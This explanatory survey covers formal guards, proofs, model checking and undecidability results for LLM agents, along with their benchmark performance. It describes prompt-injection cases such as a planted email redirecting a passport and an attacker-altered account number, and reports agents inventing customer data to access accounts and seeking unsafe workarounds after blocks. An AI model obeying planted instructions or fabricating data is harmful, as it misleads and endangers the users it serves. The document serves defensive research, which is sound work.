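The design grew out of medical billing in Arizona, where a public insurance program limits how many laboratory drug tests it covers. Patients whose last positive result was at least 90 days ago may have three tests in 90 days. If the last positive result was within the past 30 days, they may have one every seven days. In the paper's example, a patient in the 90-day group has a negative laboratory test on March 23. On March 26 a quick screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a laboratory test to confirm it. A billing agent that still lists the patient in the 90-day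 group would count this test as covered. But the positive screening has moved the patient into the group limited to one test every seven days, and the March 23 test has already used that allowance. The meta-agent avoids the mistake because it has access to the laboratory's records as well as the billing records.

The main theorem is that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every reachable state, for every possible sequence of oracle answers. It covers prompt injection (instructions planted in text that the model reads), malicious proposals, bugs in the agents, and any order of events. The proof has the same structure as the one for the refund agent, but the step check is nearly automatic because the meta-agent tests the invariants themselves on the new state, whereas the refund guard tests a condition on the action. Another theorem shows that the log gains exactly one entry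 per decision and that nobody can change an entry afterwards.

Both theorems assume that no other code can change the shared state. The formal version ensures this through its type system, but Aaron Sterling, who wrote the paper, notes that real software has bugs and recommends a separate monitoring layer around each agent. The theorems also don't cover whether the system records outside events faithfully or whether it ever gets anything done.

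### A proof with every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove, in the proof language Lean, that each tool call respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid.

In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000 including fees. The passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from a language model that both sides chose in advance. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee. It pays this out once the agency's agent proves that the work is complete, and returns it if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

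The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to prove is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address. The agent tries to do so, but the call fails because no valid proof exists that the address belongs to the consulate. The Airlock blocks both calls even though it cannot detect the commission or the planted instruction.

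The contract is a condition C on states. Each tool has a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i from state s may pass through s′ or end there. The agent sees only part of the state, called View(s). To make a call when it sees v, it must prove that every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s) meets two requirements:

- There is at least one s′ with D(i, s, s′).
- Every s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C.

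The requirement on every s′ is the step check of an inductive invariant, applied to a single call. For the refund agent, a person does this check once, in advance, for everything the guard allows, whereas here the agent does it for one action at a time. The proof has to cover every state that looks like v for the same reason that Alglave and Cousot's guard accounts for every world that looks the same. Requiring that some s′ exists rules out calls for which the model lists no outcomes, since "every outcome satisfies C" would then be true simply because there were none.

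Ciliberto and colleagues proved that C holds at every moment while the contract is active, even halfway through a call, and for every possible agent. The proof assumes that the proof checker is correct, that the agent cannot bypass the Airlock, and that each tool's model includes everything that could happen during a call, such as an extra fee or a hotel canceling. The guarantee also covers only what is in the contract. The hotel clause refers to the recorded rating, so a bad hotel with a high enough recorded rating could still pass.

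This design allows a wider range of rules than Agentic Redux, whose meta-agent has to decide each case on the spot and so needs invariants that are easy to compute. A contract clause can be any precise statement. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, for which it is much easier to state that the car must not crash than to list every situation in which braking is safe. But the Airlock also refuses safe actions when the agent cannot find a proof. This hardly matters for a budget, since Lean can do routine arithmetic automatically, but harder clauses may take a lot of computation for each call.

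### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Some harmful actions look normal if one considers only the action and the state. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and an attacker has changed the account number in the file containing the bill. The user did ask for the payment and the amount is correct, but the account number came from the attacker. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts what untrusted data can affect.

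Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records each value's sources, and checks them before every tool call. Planted text can change a value but not add a tool call to the program.

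Microsoft's FIDES, from the same year, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. After the model has read untrusted text, FIDES treats the model's next proposals as untrusted too, and a policy can bar them from using sensitive tools. The model can avoid having its proposals marked untrusted by passing the text along in a variable without reading it. Neither system relies on the model to recognize an attack.

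Researchers often test such defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report in *NOMOS* that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in its headline configuration, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Across six model configurations, the drop in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

Some newer systems put the restrictions into rules about individual tool calls. In the automatic version of one of them, Progent, a language model writes the rules afresh for each user request. NOMOS instead translates an organization's written policy into a fixed guard before the agent runs. Yu and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with the same open-weight model:

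| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

With only 16 tasks, the difference between 62.5% and 70.8% could be chance. Yu and colleagues also built NOMOS themselves. Progent's developers reported better results in their own tests, where 1.0% of attacks succeeded and task completion fell by 3 points.

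The bill with the altered account number is one of these banking tasks. Progent bases its rules on the user's request, which names the file but not the account, so the attacker's number gets through. NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. This blocks the attacker's number, but it also blocks the real one when the bill is unaltered, because that number also appears only in the file. The guard has no information to distinguish the two cases, so the only sound choice is to refuse both. The policy also permits injected payments to anyone already in the transaction history, and the agent sent one in 8 of 288 attacked runs.

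### What a guard cannot enforce

A guard that only watches a run and stops it when necessary can enforce only safety properties. Fred Schneider proved this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Such a guard has to decide from the finite trace so far, so if it stops one run after a certain beginning, it stops every run with that beginning. The runs it lets through are therefore those without a forbidden beginning, and a set of runs defined this way is a safety property.

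"A customer with a valid claim eventually gets paid" is a liveness property. No finite trace violates it, so the guard never reaches a point where it should step in. Stopping the run would only ensure that the customer never gets paid.

Such a guard also can't enforce information-flow policies, for a different reason. Whether a planted instruction influenced a payment depends on what the agent would have done without it, so checking this requires comparing two runs, and the guard observes only one. Practical systems therefore enforce a stricter safety property, for example that no account number from an untrusted file ever reaches the payment tool. This also blocks some harmless actions, including payment of the honest bill.

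A system that can act can guarantee more than one that can only stop things. The refund agent's orchestrator hands the conversation to a human when the model calls run out, and the Airlock returns the €300 before the deadline passes. Both replace "eventually" with a fixed limit and take the necessary action themselves, but neither can make the model do its job well.

Alglave and Cousot point out that a guard can be sound and still reject everything. Yu and colleagues found a rule that nearly did this. A language model had translated the instruction "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. NOMOS checks its rules for such deadlocks before using them.

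### The cost in completed tasks

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known figures on how guards affect task completion. A verifier could block 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The tests used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model worked alone, with a planner and a general verifier, and with a verifier that also had the company's policy. Three repetitions of each task in each setup made 2,970 runs.

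These figures are weaker evidence against guards than they seem. The 94% comes from one combination of model and task, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, so no invariant proof could rely on it. After three consecutive rejections, the software also let the last proposal through. However, it did so in only 28 runs, and treating those runs as failures would have changed the outcome of just one.

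The agents did just as badly without a verifier. They completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks safely and correctly, depending on the model and the type of task. With the policy verifier, the range was 0% to 4.7%. The overall success rate, which includes unsafe runs, also changed little. The largest drop was from 28.7% to 25.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks. The policy verifier's clearest drawback was the extra computing, since it multiplied the number of tokens per run by 2.0 to 2.8.

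Most of the unsafe runs involved made-up data. In one retail task, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the model looked up a "John Doe" with zip code 12345 and got into an account. GPT-OSS-20B invented data like this in 93.7% of its retail runs. Sah and colleagues suggest a check in ordinary code that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. Proofs can use this kind of guard.

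*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, attributes the low rate of safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. The results without a verifier suggest a simpler explanation: these models could rarely do the tasks safely in the first place. Dantas and colleagues also rate the certainty of the finding as very low, because nobody has independently replicated it.

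Guards written in ordinary code have done better. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four of them to the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated. The guards helped because the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without an error message. A forbidden cancellation makes the database wrong and the task fail, but if a guard refuses it, the agent gets another chance. On retail tasks, where the tools already refuse most forbidden changes, the guards made little difference.

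Nearly all of the gain came from one guard, which checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation and was right all 161 times it fired. Another guard was right only 5% of the time. Reddy and colleagues let a call through if a guard crashes. This stops bugs in the guards from blocking legitimate work, but any invariant proof would then have to assume that the guards never crash.

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on τ²-bench. With it, the share of the agent's changes to airline records that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent made far fewer changes, 116 compared with 353, but completed at least as many tasks. On retail tasks, the share of violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

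Each of these guards enforces rules written for one particular business. Generic rules seem to interrupt more harmless work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test that applied general-purpose monitoring rules to recorded AgentDojo runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs, which a guard that blocked every flagged run would have interrupted.

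## What can be checked about an agent's workflow before it runs?

A guard checks an agent's actions while it runs, but a program can find some mistakes earlier by searching a model of the workflow. For example, it can find that a workflow drafts an email but has no step for sending it. The model has to be small enough to search, and developers have to state their requirements in a form the program can evaluate.

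### Stating requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977 as a way to state what programs should do. One version, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes a single run with operators such as these:

- G p, "always p", means that p is true now and in every later state.
- F p, "eventually p", means that p is true now or in some later state.
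- p U q, "p until q", means that q is true now or later, and p is true in every state before that.

For the refund agent, the spending limit is G (t ≤ 100) and the identity rule is G (v = 0 → t = 0), where the arrow means "implies". A formula can contain several operators, as in G (v = 1 → F (t > 0)), which requires that every verified customer has received a refund or eventually will.

Another version, computation tree logic (CTL), covers the different ways a run could continue from the same state. Each operator in CTL has A ("on every run from here") or E ("on at least one run from here") in front of it. In the refund agent's start state, EF (t > 0) is true because some runs lead to a refund, and AF (t > 0) is false because others do not.

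### Searching every reachable state

A model checker is a program that determines whether a model satisfies a formula. For a safety property, it begins at the start state, adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats this until no new states appear. If it finds a state that violates the property, it reports the path to that state as a counterexample. The language model is again an arbitrary oracle, so the search tries every proposal it could make.

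Suppose a programmer gets the refund agent's guard slightly wrong. The guard should check that the total after the refund is at most $100, but it only checks that the customer is verified and the total before the refund is below $100. The search for a violation of G (t ≤ 100) goes like this:

| Model calls so far | States (v, t, k) the search adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 20) |
| 1 | (0, 0, 19) and (1, 0, 19) |
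| 2 | (0, 0, 18), and (1, t, 18) for t = 0, 10, …, 100 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 17), (1, t, 17) for t = 0, 10, …, 100, and then (1, 110, 17) |

The last state violates the limit. If the search tries smaller refunds first, this is the 28th state it reaches. The counterexample is:

1. (0, 0, 20): the customer passes the identity check.
2. (1, 0, 19): the agent refunds $10.
3. (1, 10, 18): the agent refunds $100, which the guard allows because 10 is below 100.
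4. (1, 110, 17): the total is over the limit.

This counterexample is as short as possible because the search checks every two-step run before any three-step run. A tester who tried only one refund per conversation would have missed the bug.

With the correct guard, the search adds 1 state, then 2, then 12 for each of the remaining 19 values of k, for a total of 231. None of these states violates either rule. This proves the same result as the inductive invariant did, but doesn't require finding an invariant.

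A liveness property needs a different search, because only an infinite run can violate it. In a finite model, an infinite run must repeat a state, so the checker looks for a loop in which the required event never happens. For AF (t > 0), it finds 20 replies that lead to (0, 0, 0), where the agent stays forever.

The main limitation is the number of states. Each yes-or-no fact that developers add to the state can double that number, so 30 such facts can multiply it by about a billion.

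### A model of an agent that manages other agents

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, apply temporal logic to a host agent, which splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools. In their example, a user asks for a budget and a $1,000 investment. One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk, and a third makes the investment. The host agent is a tuple with eight parts:

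- 𝒜, the other agents;
- ℰ, all external entities, meaning those agents and the tools;
- 𝒯, the user tasks, each consisting of a request and a response;
- ℛ, a registry of what each entity can do and how to call it;
- 𝒞, a core that uses a language model to work out what the user wants;
- 𝒪, a component that splits the task into sub-tasks, runs them and combines the results;
- 𝒞_ℒ, a layer that handles communication with the external entities;
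- 𝒮_ℋ, the set of states.

A second model describes a single sub-task, which moves between states such as "created", "in progress", "failed" and "completed". Allegrini and colleagues state 16 properties for the host and 14 for the sub-tasks. The first property of the host is a liveness property:

AG (Req_U → AF Resp_H).

On every run, whenever a user makes a request, the host eventually responds. The ninth is a safety property:

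AG (CL.invoke(EE, prot, payload) → VM(EE)).

The host calls an external entity EE only if EE has passed validation. The call's other two arguments are the communication protocol and the data sent. The formula doesn't test the validation itself, which Allegrini and colleagues assume works correctly.

The paper does not check any running system against the 30 properties, and it leaves deriving models from code to future work. The host's tuple also has no transition function, so someone would have to write one before a model checker could search the host model.

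Such a search would probably find problems in the properties themselves. Two other properties require that a sub-task start only after the sub-tasks it depends on are complete, and that the host respond only after it has started every sub-task. If the agent that gathers market data fails permanently, the risk calculation never starts, so the host is never allowed to respond, even to report the failure. This violates the first property, unless the host replaces its plan.

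The sub-task model has a similar problem with retries. A failed sub-task can go back to being in progress and fail again, and the listed states do not include a count of attempts. A model checker would therefore find an endless loop, which violates one of the properties, that every sub-task eventually ends. Allegrini and colleagues mention that retries can run out, so the solution is probably to add a counter to the state, like k in the refund agent.

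### Reading the model from the code

Writing a model by hand takes time, and the result may not match the code. Many agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, already represent the workflow as a graph. The nodes are steps and the edges are the permitted moves between them. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a tool that reads these graphs from four frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. It labels each node by type, for example as a model call, a tool, a human reviewer, or a router that chooses the next step. Then it makes six checks:

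- The start leads to every exit.
- Every step that the start leads to can reach an exit.
- Every step other than an exit has a next step.
- Every edge out of a router has a condition.
- The workflow includes a human reviewer, if the developers require one.
- Every tool node names its tools.

In one test workflow, an agent sorts emails by urgency and then drafts and sends replies, but the developer has forgotten to connect the step that drafts normal replies to the sending step. Agentproof reports the path from the start through sorting and routing to the drafting step, where the workflow gets stuck. A guard would not detect this, because the agent stops without taking a forbidden action.

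A workflow with one human reviewer may still have a path that avoids the reviewer. An optional check removes all human nodes from the graph and searches again from the start. If the search reaches a sensitive tool, the agent can use that tool without review.

Agentproof also checks rules about the order of events. It turns each rule into a small automaton, a machine that follows the events and enters a violation state when they break the rule. The search then covers pairs of a workflow node and an automaton state, so a workflow with 12 nodes and an automaton with two states give at most 24 pairs.

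The "eventually" in these rules is weaker than in LTL. The rule that a human review must follow each email draft fails only if the agent drafts another email before the review. A workflow that drafts one email, sends it unreviewed and stops would therefore pass. A true "eventually" is a liveness property, which Agentproof's automata cannot check. The example rule for software deployments is also flawed, because it requires approval after the deployment rather than before it.

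Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, deliberately including common mistakes. Five had structural defects:

| Defect | Workflows |
|---|---|
| A step with no next step | 2 |
| An exit that the workflow never reaches | 1 |
| A router with unconditional edges | 1 |
| A tool node that names no tools | 1 |

Ten of the 18 had no human reviewer, though Xavier and colleagues say some of these may not need one. The tool can find such defects, but the results don't measure how common they are in real agents. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, so speed is not a problem.

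Agentproof can raise false alarms because it follows every edge without considering the conditions. Suppose a refund workflow has two routers. The first sends refunds over $50 to a human reviewer and lets smaller ones skip the review. The second, later in the workflow, sends refunds over $50 to one payment tool and smaller ones to another. The graph contains a path that skips the review and ends at the tool for large payments. No refund can take this path, because its amount would have to be both above and below $50, but Agentproof would still report it. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

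They proved that the search never misses a violation of a rule, because every real run follows some path in the graph. The proof assumes that the graph is correct. In LangGraph workflows, the tool identifies human reviewers by the word "human" in the node's name. A reviewer node called "manager_approval" would count as a model call and cause a false alarm. A node called "humanize_text", which makes a draft sound friendlier, would presumably count as a reviewer and could hide a real violation.

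### Checking that the steps fit together

λ_A, the formal language for agents that Liu presented in April 2026, can catch a step whose output the next step cannot use. It is based on the lambda calculus, a notation in which λx.e means the function that takes x and returns e. Every part of an agent has a type, such as Str → Str for a model call. If f has type A → B and g has type B → C, the composition f ≫ g runs f and then g, and has type A → C. Running two model calls in parallel gives a pair of texts. A step that expects a single text cannot come next until another step has merged the two.

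A well-typed agent never gets stuck, meaning that it never reaches an unfinished state in which no rule of the language applies. This is the type safety theorem, and its proof has two parts. Progress means that a well-typed agent either has finished or can take another step. Preservation means that the agent is still well typed after each step, so being well typed is an inductive invariant.

Liu wrote the proofs in Coq, a proof language similar to Lean. The paper's abstract reports 42 theorems and no gaps, but its limitations section reports 43 completed proofs and five statements accepted without proof. One of these statements concerns preservation for agents that branch. If it is still unproved, Coq has not fully checked type safety for those agents. The proof that bounded loops terminate is complete according to both the abstract and the limitations section.

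A bounded loop, fix_n, repeats its body at most n times. The body receives a function s and calls it to continue the loop. When n reaches 0, the loop returns its input unchanged. Liu also bounds the loop's total resource use at n times the most that any single pass can use. A research agent with n = 20 could make two calls per pass, so its bound was 40 calls, and it made 15.

The cost bound makes sense if the body calls s at most once per pass. But simple types don't count how often a function uses its argument, so the body λs.λx.s(s x) has a valid type even though it calls s twice. Suppose s stands for the same loop with n − 1 passes left, as in the usual rule for such loops. The number of times the body runs is then

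U(n) = 1 + 2U(n − 1), with U(0) = 0,

which gives U(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. For n = 3 the body runs 7 times, and for n = 20 it runs 1,048,575 times.

The loop still terminates, because n is smaller in each call to s. But if every pass also called the language model once, the agent would make over a million calls instead of 20. A bound proportional to n therefore requires an extra rule that limits the body to one call to s per pass. Ordinary agent loops seem to follow this rule. In Liu's translation of an AutoGen group chat, for example, each speaker's turn ends with a single call to s.

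### What 835 configuration files leave out

Liu also built a lint tool, which checks a file for likely mistakes without running it, and applied it to 835 agent configurations from GitHub. These are text files, mostly in YAML format, that list settings such as an agent's instructions, language model and tools. The tool flagged 786 of them (94.1%) as structurally incomplete, meaning that the file alone does not define a complete agent in λ_A.

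Most of these agents probably work. More than half of the files, 441, were for CrewAI, where developers normally define tools in Python code rather than in these files. The most common finding, in 483 files, was that the agent had no tool for ending its loop. In 300 of these, the framework itself ends the loop, and another 95 set a maximum number of steps. The checker found no stopping mechanism in the other 88, so those agents are the most likely to run forever.

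Liu checked 50 errors the tool reported in files for other frameworks against the accompanying code. Of these, 27 were genuine, a precision of 54%. In the other 23 cases, the code supplied what the file left out. When the tool analyzed the Python code as well, precision on the same sample rose to 96%, so most of the false alarms came from reading only part of the agent's definition. In a test of the rules on deliberately damaged configurations, the tool found all 42 faults and raised no false alarms on the 10 originals.

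### Asking a solver for a counterexample

An SMT solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, including constraints on numbers or text. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".) To check the refund agent's faulty guard, a developer would ask for a total t and a refund a such that

0 ≤ t ≤ 100, 10 ≤ a ≤ 100, t < 100 and t + a > 100.

The solver might return t = 60 and a = 50. If the correct guard, t + a ≤ 100, replaces t < 100, the constraints contradict each other and the solver reports that no solution exists. It doesn't list the states one by one, so the method would also work if refunds could be any number of cents. But the solver considers every state that satisfies the constraints, so its counterexample may be a state that no run reaches.

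This method suits permissions, which are mostly conditions on who makes a request, which tool it involves and what the tool would act on. Suppose an agent may change any file whose path starts with "reports/", but company policy prohibits agents from changing anything under "reports/payroll/". The developer uses the solver to search for a request that the permissions allow and the policy forbids, and it could return a change to "reports/payroll/may.csv". When a solver shows that no such request exists, the permissions never allow anything the policy forbids, provided that both sets of constraints are accurate.

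### Assuming that each step works

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, argue that SMT solvers struggle with higher-order reasoning, which includes statements about functions and properties themselves, so they use Lean instead. Their library first checks the workflow's structure, for example whether an earlier step produces every variable that a later step reads. It then gives each step preconditions, which must be true before the step, and postconditions, which should be true after it. A workflow passes if the earlier steps establish every step's preconditions. This catches, for instance, a step that reads a field in a data record when no earlier step fills in that field.

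The check relies on an assumption, called LLMExec, that if a step's preconditions are true, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the postconditions. This is much weaker than assuming that it always does. A workflow that passes the check could succeed if every call went well, but the check doesn't estimate how likely that is. If the model is treated as an arbitrary oracle, any step might fail.

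For this reason, the library also examines finished runs to find the step where a run went wrong. Lean or ordinary code checks the postconditions that have precise definitions, and a language model judges the rest. A language model also writes the preconditions and postconditions from the workflow's instructions, so a mistake in them could let a faulty workflow pass.

Wang and colleagues tested five language models on 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed the check did better than those that failed it, by an average of 14.80% on the programming problems and 9.07% on the questions. This suggests the check is useful for choosing between workflows, but it doesn't show that the missing conditions caused the failures, since a carelessly written workflow may have other faults too.

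A second tool, LeanEvolve, revises a workflow after a failed run and tries the same problem again. It improved results on the programming problems by a further 7.47% on average. Some of this gain may come from having another attempt, especially because the tool can use error messages from the problem's own tests.

### How memory limits what can be checked

The refund agent is easy to search because it stores only three small numbers. Koohestani and colleagues classify agents by the kind of memory that the orchestrator lets them keep between steps. The kind of memory determines which sets of traces are possible, and therefore which methods of checking work:

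| Memory | Possible traces form | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, limited amount | a regular language | search all states |
| A call stack | a context-free language | use methods for pushdown systems |
| Unlimited storage that the agent can read and write | a recursively enumerable language | no general method for many questions |

Here, a language is a set of sequences, and it is regular if a machine with finitely many states can recognize it. The refund agent's traces form a regular language if we also group the possible messages and outputs into finitely many kinds. The result requires the state to include everything in the agent's memory that can affect its later decisions. If the orchestrator also kept a note about the customer's mood and used it to choose prompts, a model with only v, t and k would be incomplete.

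A call stack is useful when agents delegate work. Agent A may pause to call agent B, which may pause to call A again. Each task resumes where it left off when the call it made returns. The stack stores the paused tasks, and only the most recent one is accessible. Calls and returns must match like brackets, and no finite-state machine can check this for every nesting depth, because it would have to keep track of an unlimited number of open calls.

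A computer can still check whether such a system ever reaches a bad state, provided there are finitely many states apart from the stack. For each agent and each state in which it can be called, the checker works out the states in which the agent can return. There are finitely many of these combinations, and the checker can use them without following every nested call. This works even when two agents keep delegating the same task to each other and the stack grows forever.

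An agent with unlimited storage that it can read and change anywhere can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Its possible traces are recursively enumerable, so a program can list them one by one. If a bad trace exists, the program will eventually find it, but if none exists, the search may never end. For many questions about such agents, no general procedure always gives the right answer.

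The classification depends on what the agent could store. Giving the refund agent a notes file of unlimited size would move it from the first class to the third, even if it rarely wrote anything. Limiting the file to 1,000 bytes would make the agent finite again, but the file could still have 2^8000, or about 10^2408, different contents. Koohestani and colleagues recommend giving an agent the weakest kind of memory that its task allows. For the refund agent, a developer could replace the notes file with a few fields that have fixed options, such as the reason for the refund. Adding a field with five possible reasons and a blank option would increase the number of reachable states from 231 to at most 1,386.

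## Which questions can no general procedure answer?

The best-known question that no general procedure can answer is whether a given program ever stops on a given input. This is called the halting problem, and in 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no program can solve it correctly in every case.

Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any given program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that passes its own code to H, loops forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

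### From halting to safety

Consider an agent that does two things:

1. It runs some program T on an input I, cut off from the outside world.
2. If T stops, the agent pays out $1,000, which its rules forbid.

This agent is safe exactly when T never stops on I. Suppose a checker could tell, for every agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. To find out whether T stops on I, one could build this agent and give it to the checker. That would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

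Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result in a theorem published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, rather than properties of its code, such as length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof generalizes the same reduction. Suppose a program that never outputs anything has the property, and let q be a program that lacks it. A new program can run T on I and then behave exactly like q. If T never stops, the new program never outputs anything, so it has the property. If T stops, the new program computes the same thing as q, so it lacks the property. A procedure that decides the property would therefore also decide whether T stops. If the silent program lacks the property, the same proof works with a q that has it.

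### The claim that AI cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reduction to AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Its program HaltHarm runs a machine T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans(). The paper concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm people.

One particular AI might still be easy to check. To rule that out, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program in its input, and that this input D, the state of the world, may contain any program. Under these assumptions the question is undecidable even for a single fixed R, because D could contain HaltHarm with any T and I.

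They then define containment as a strategy that stops R whenever it would do harm and allows it otherwise. This definition is demanding because the strategy may never block a harmless run. It also requires predicting whether R would do harm, which a guard does not need to do. A guard could let HaltHarm run T for any length of time and refuse the call to HarmHumans() if it ever came. The refund agent's guard works this way. It changes what every program can do so that all of them respect the limit, instead of deciding which programs are safe, so its proof does not conflict with Rice's theorem.

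The guard must still detect harmful actions. A refund over $100 is easy to detect, but harm to people is much harder because the name of the routine being called seldom shows that the call will hurt someone.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reach a similar impossibility result in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume a judge already exists, a program J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. An AI model M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) is true for every i. If a verifier could decide this for every model, a hostile developer could build a model that runs the verifier on its own code. Like program D, this model would do the opposite of what the verifier predicts, giving an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it and only acceptable outputs if the verifier rejects it. Melo and colleagues conclude, more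 hopefully, that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones afterwards.

Undecidability applies to a whole family of questions. A single run of a single program either stops or doesn't, and a system that could run any program may mostly run very predictable ones. This weakens the argument in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), which reasons from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will display undecidable behavior.

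### One program at a time

The most common reply is that nobody needs to check all programs. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a research center on existential risk in Cambridge, compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers likewise reason about particular programs every day, and have formally verified some as complex as an operating system.

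The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard containment is, also illustrates this reply. Among all simple Turing machines with n states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols. No program can identify busy beavers for every n. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, even n = 5 was unsettled, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 the online collaboration Busy Beaver Challenge settled that case with a proof checked in Coq. With no general method available, the collaborators combined several methods and handled the hardest machines individually.

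However, a particular program can be extremely hard to check. For example, an agent might search for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2, and pay out $1,000 if it finds any. The agent is safe, but showing this means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs. Even an AI that beats people at every task they routinely face could be designed without this ability, since useful tasks are not arbitrary. But many current agents have it because they write and run code. So for O'Connor's self-programmed agents, no program can always tell whether a given response will ever lead to another model call.

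CSER acknowledges that complex programs may still have unintended consequences and considers this a serious source of risk. The reply shows that checking a given AI may be possible, but gives no reason to expect it to take little effort.

### Step limits and what they cost

A time limit makes halting trivial to prove, because an agent forced to stop after a million steps will halt. Melo and colleagues propose building such limits into AI systems. An ordinary neural network already has one, because it applies a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, to its input. Loops remove this guarantee, since a language model generates tokens until it produces one that marks the end, which might never happen. The surrounding software therefore stops it after a set number of tokens. An agent runs the model inside another loop, which needs its own limit.

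Melo and colleagues suggest that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable, but this is true only if the number of possible inputs is also limited. For example, an agent could respond to a message of n characters by running T for n steps and paying out $1,000 if T has halted by then. It would answer every message in finite time. But if messages can have any length, the agent is safe exactly when T never halts, so a general procedure for deciding whether such agents are safe would also solve the halting problem.

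Melo and colleagues fix the input length at L bits in their own example, so a checker can try all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output. They recommend keeping the number of cases near 2^80 rather than the 2^1,000,000 possible states of a one-megabit memory. An 80-bit input holds only ten characters of plain text, yet checking all 2^80 cases at a billion a second would take about 38 million years, or 38 years on a million such machines.

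Exhaustive checking would take 2^L checks in advance, so Melo and colleagues prefer a filter that needs only one check per output. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a standard one that the judge accepts. This is essentially a guard, and has a guard's limitations. For example, a judge that looks at one output at a time would approve 20 separate refunds of $100. Someone also has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty. They also stress that even when alignment is decidable, the check may well show that the system is unsafe.

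They also propose subtracting from the system's reward a penalty C(t) that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system chooses its actions to maximize that reward, whereas a counter in the surrounding software can guarantee halting without that assumption.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finite systems are also hard to check. Checking a single finite system is decidable but PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. All known methods for PSPACE-hard problems take exponential time in the worst case.

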